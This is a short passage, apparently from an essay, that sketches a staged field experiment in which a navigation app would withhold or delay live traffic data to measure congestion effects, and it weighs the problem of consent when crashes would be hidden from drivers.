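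An app company could test for this harm on real streets by turning off live data for a random 25% of its users, then 50%, and so on. Each stage would have to last weeks rather than a day, so that drivers could get used to it. A shorter version of Noussair and Qiao's six-driver game would have shown only the early harm from information, not the later benefit. Rival apps would have to take part as well, or users would switch to one that still showed the jams. The researchers would also need travel times for residential streets and for people who don't use an app.

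The same experiment could help separate the two causes of harm. In some periods the company could show everybody ten-minute-old data to measure the damage from bad timing. In others it could add Google's hidden charges on busy segments to see how much of the remaining delay comes from drivers ignoring one another.

Consent would be a bigger problem than it was for Google, because the company would sometimes have to hide a crash from drivers heading towards it. The company could still report crashes and road closures to everyone, but the experiment would then not test the information that probably helps drivers most.
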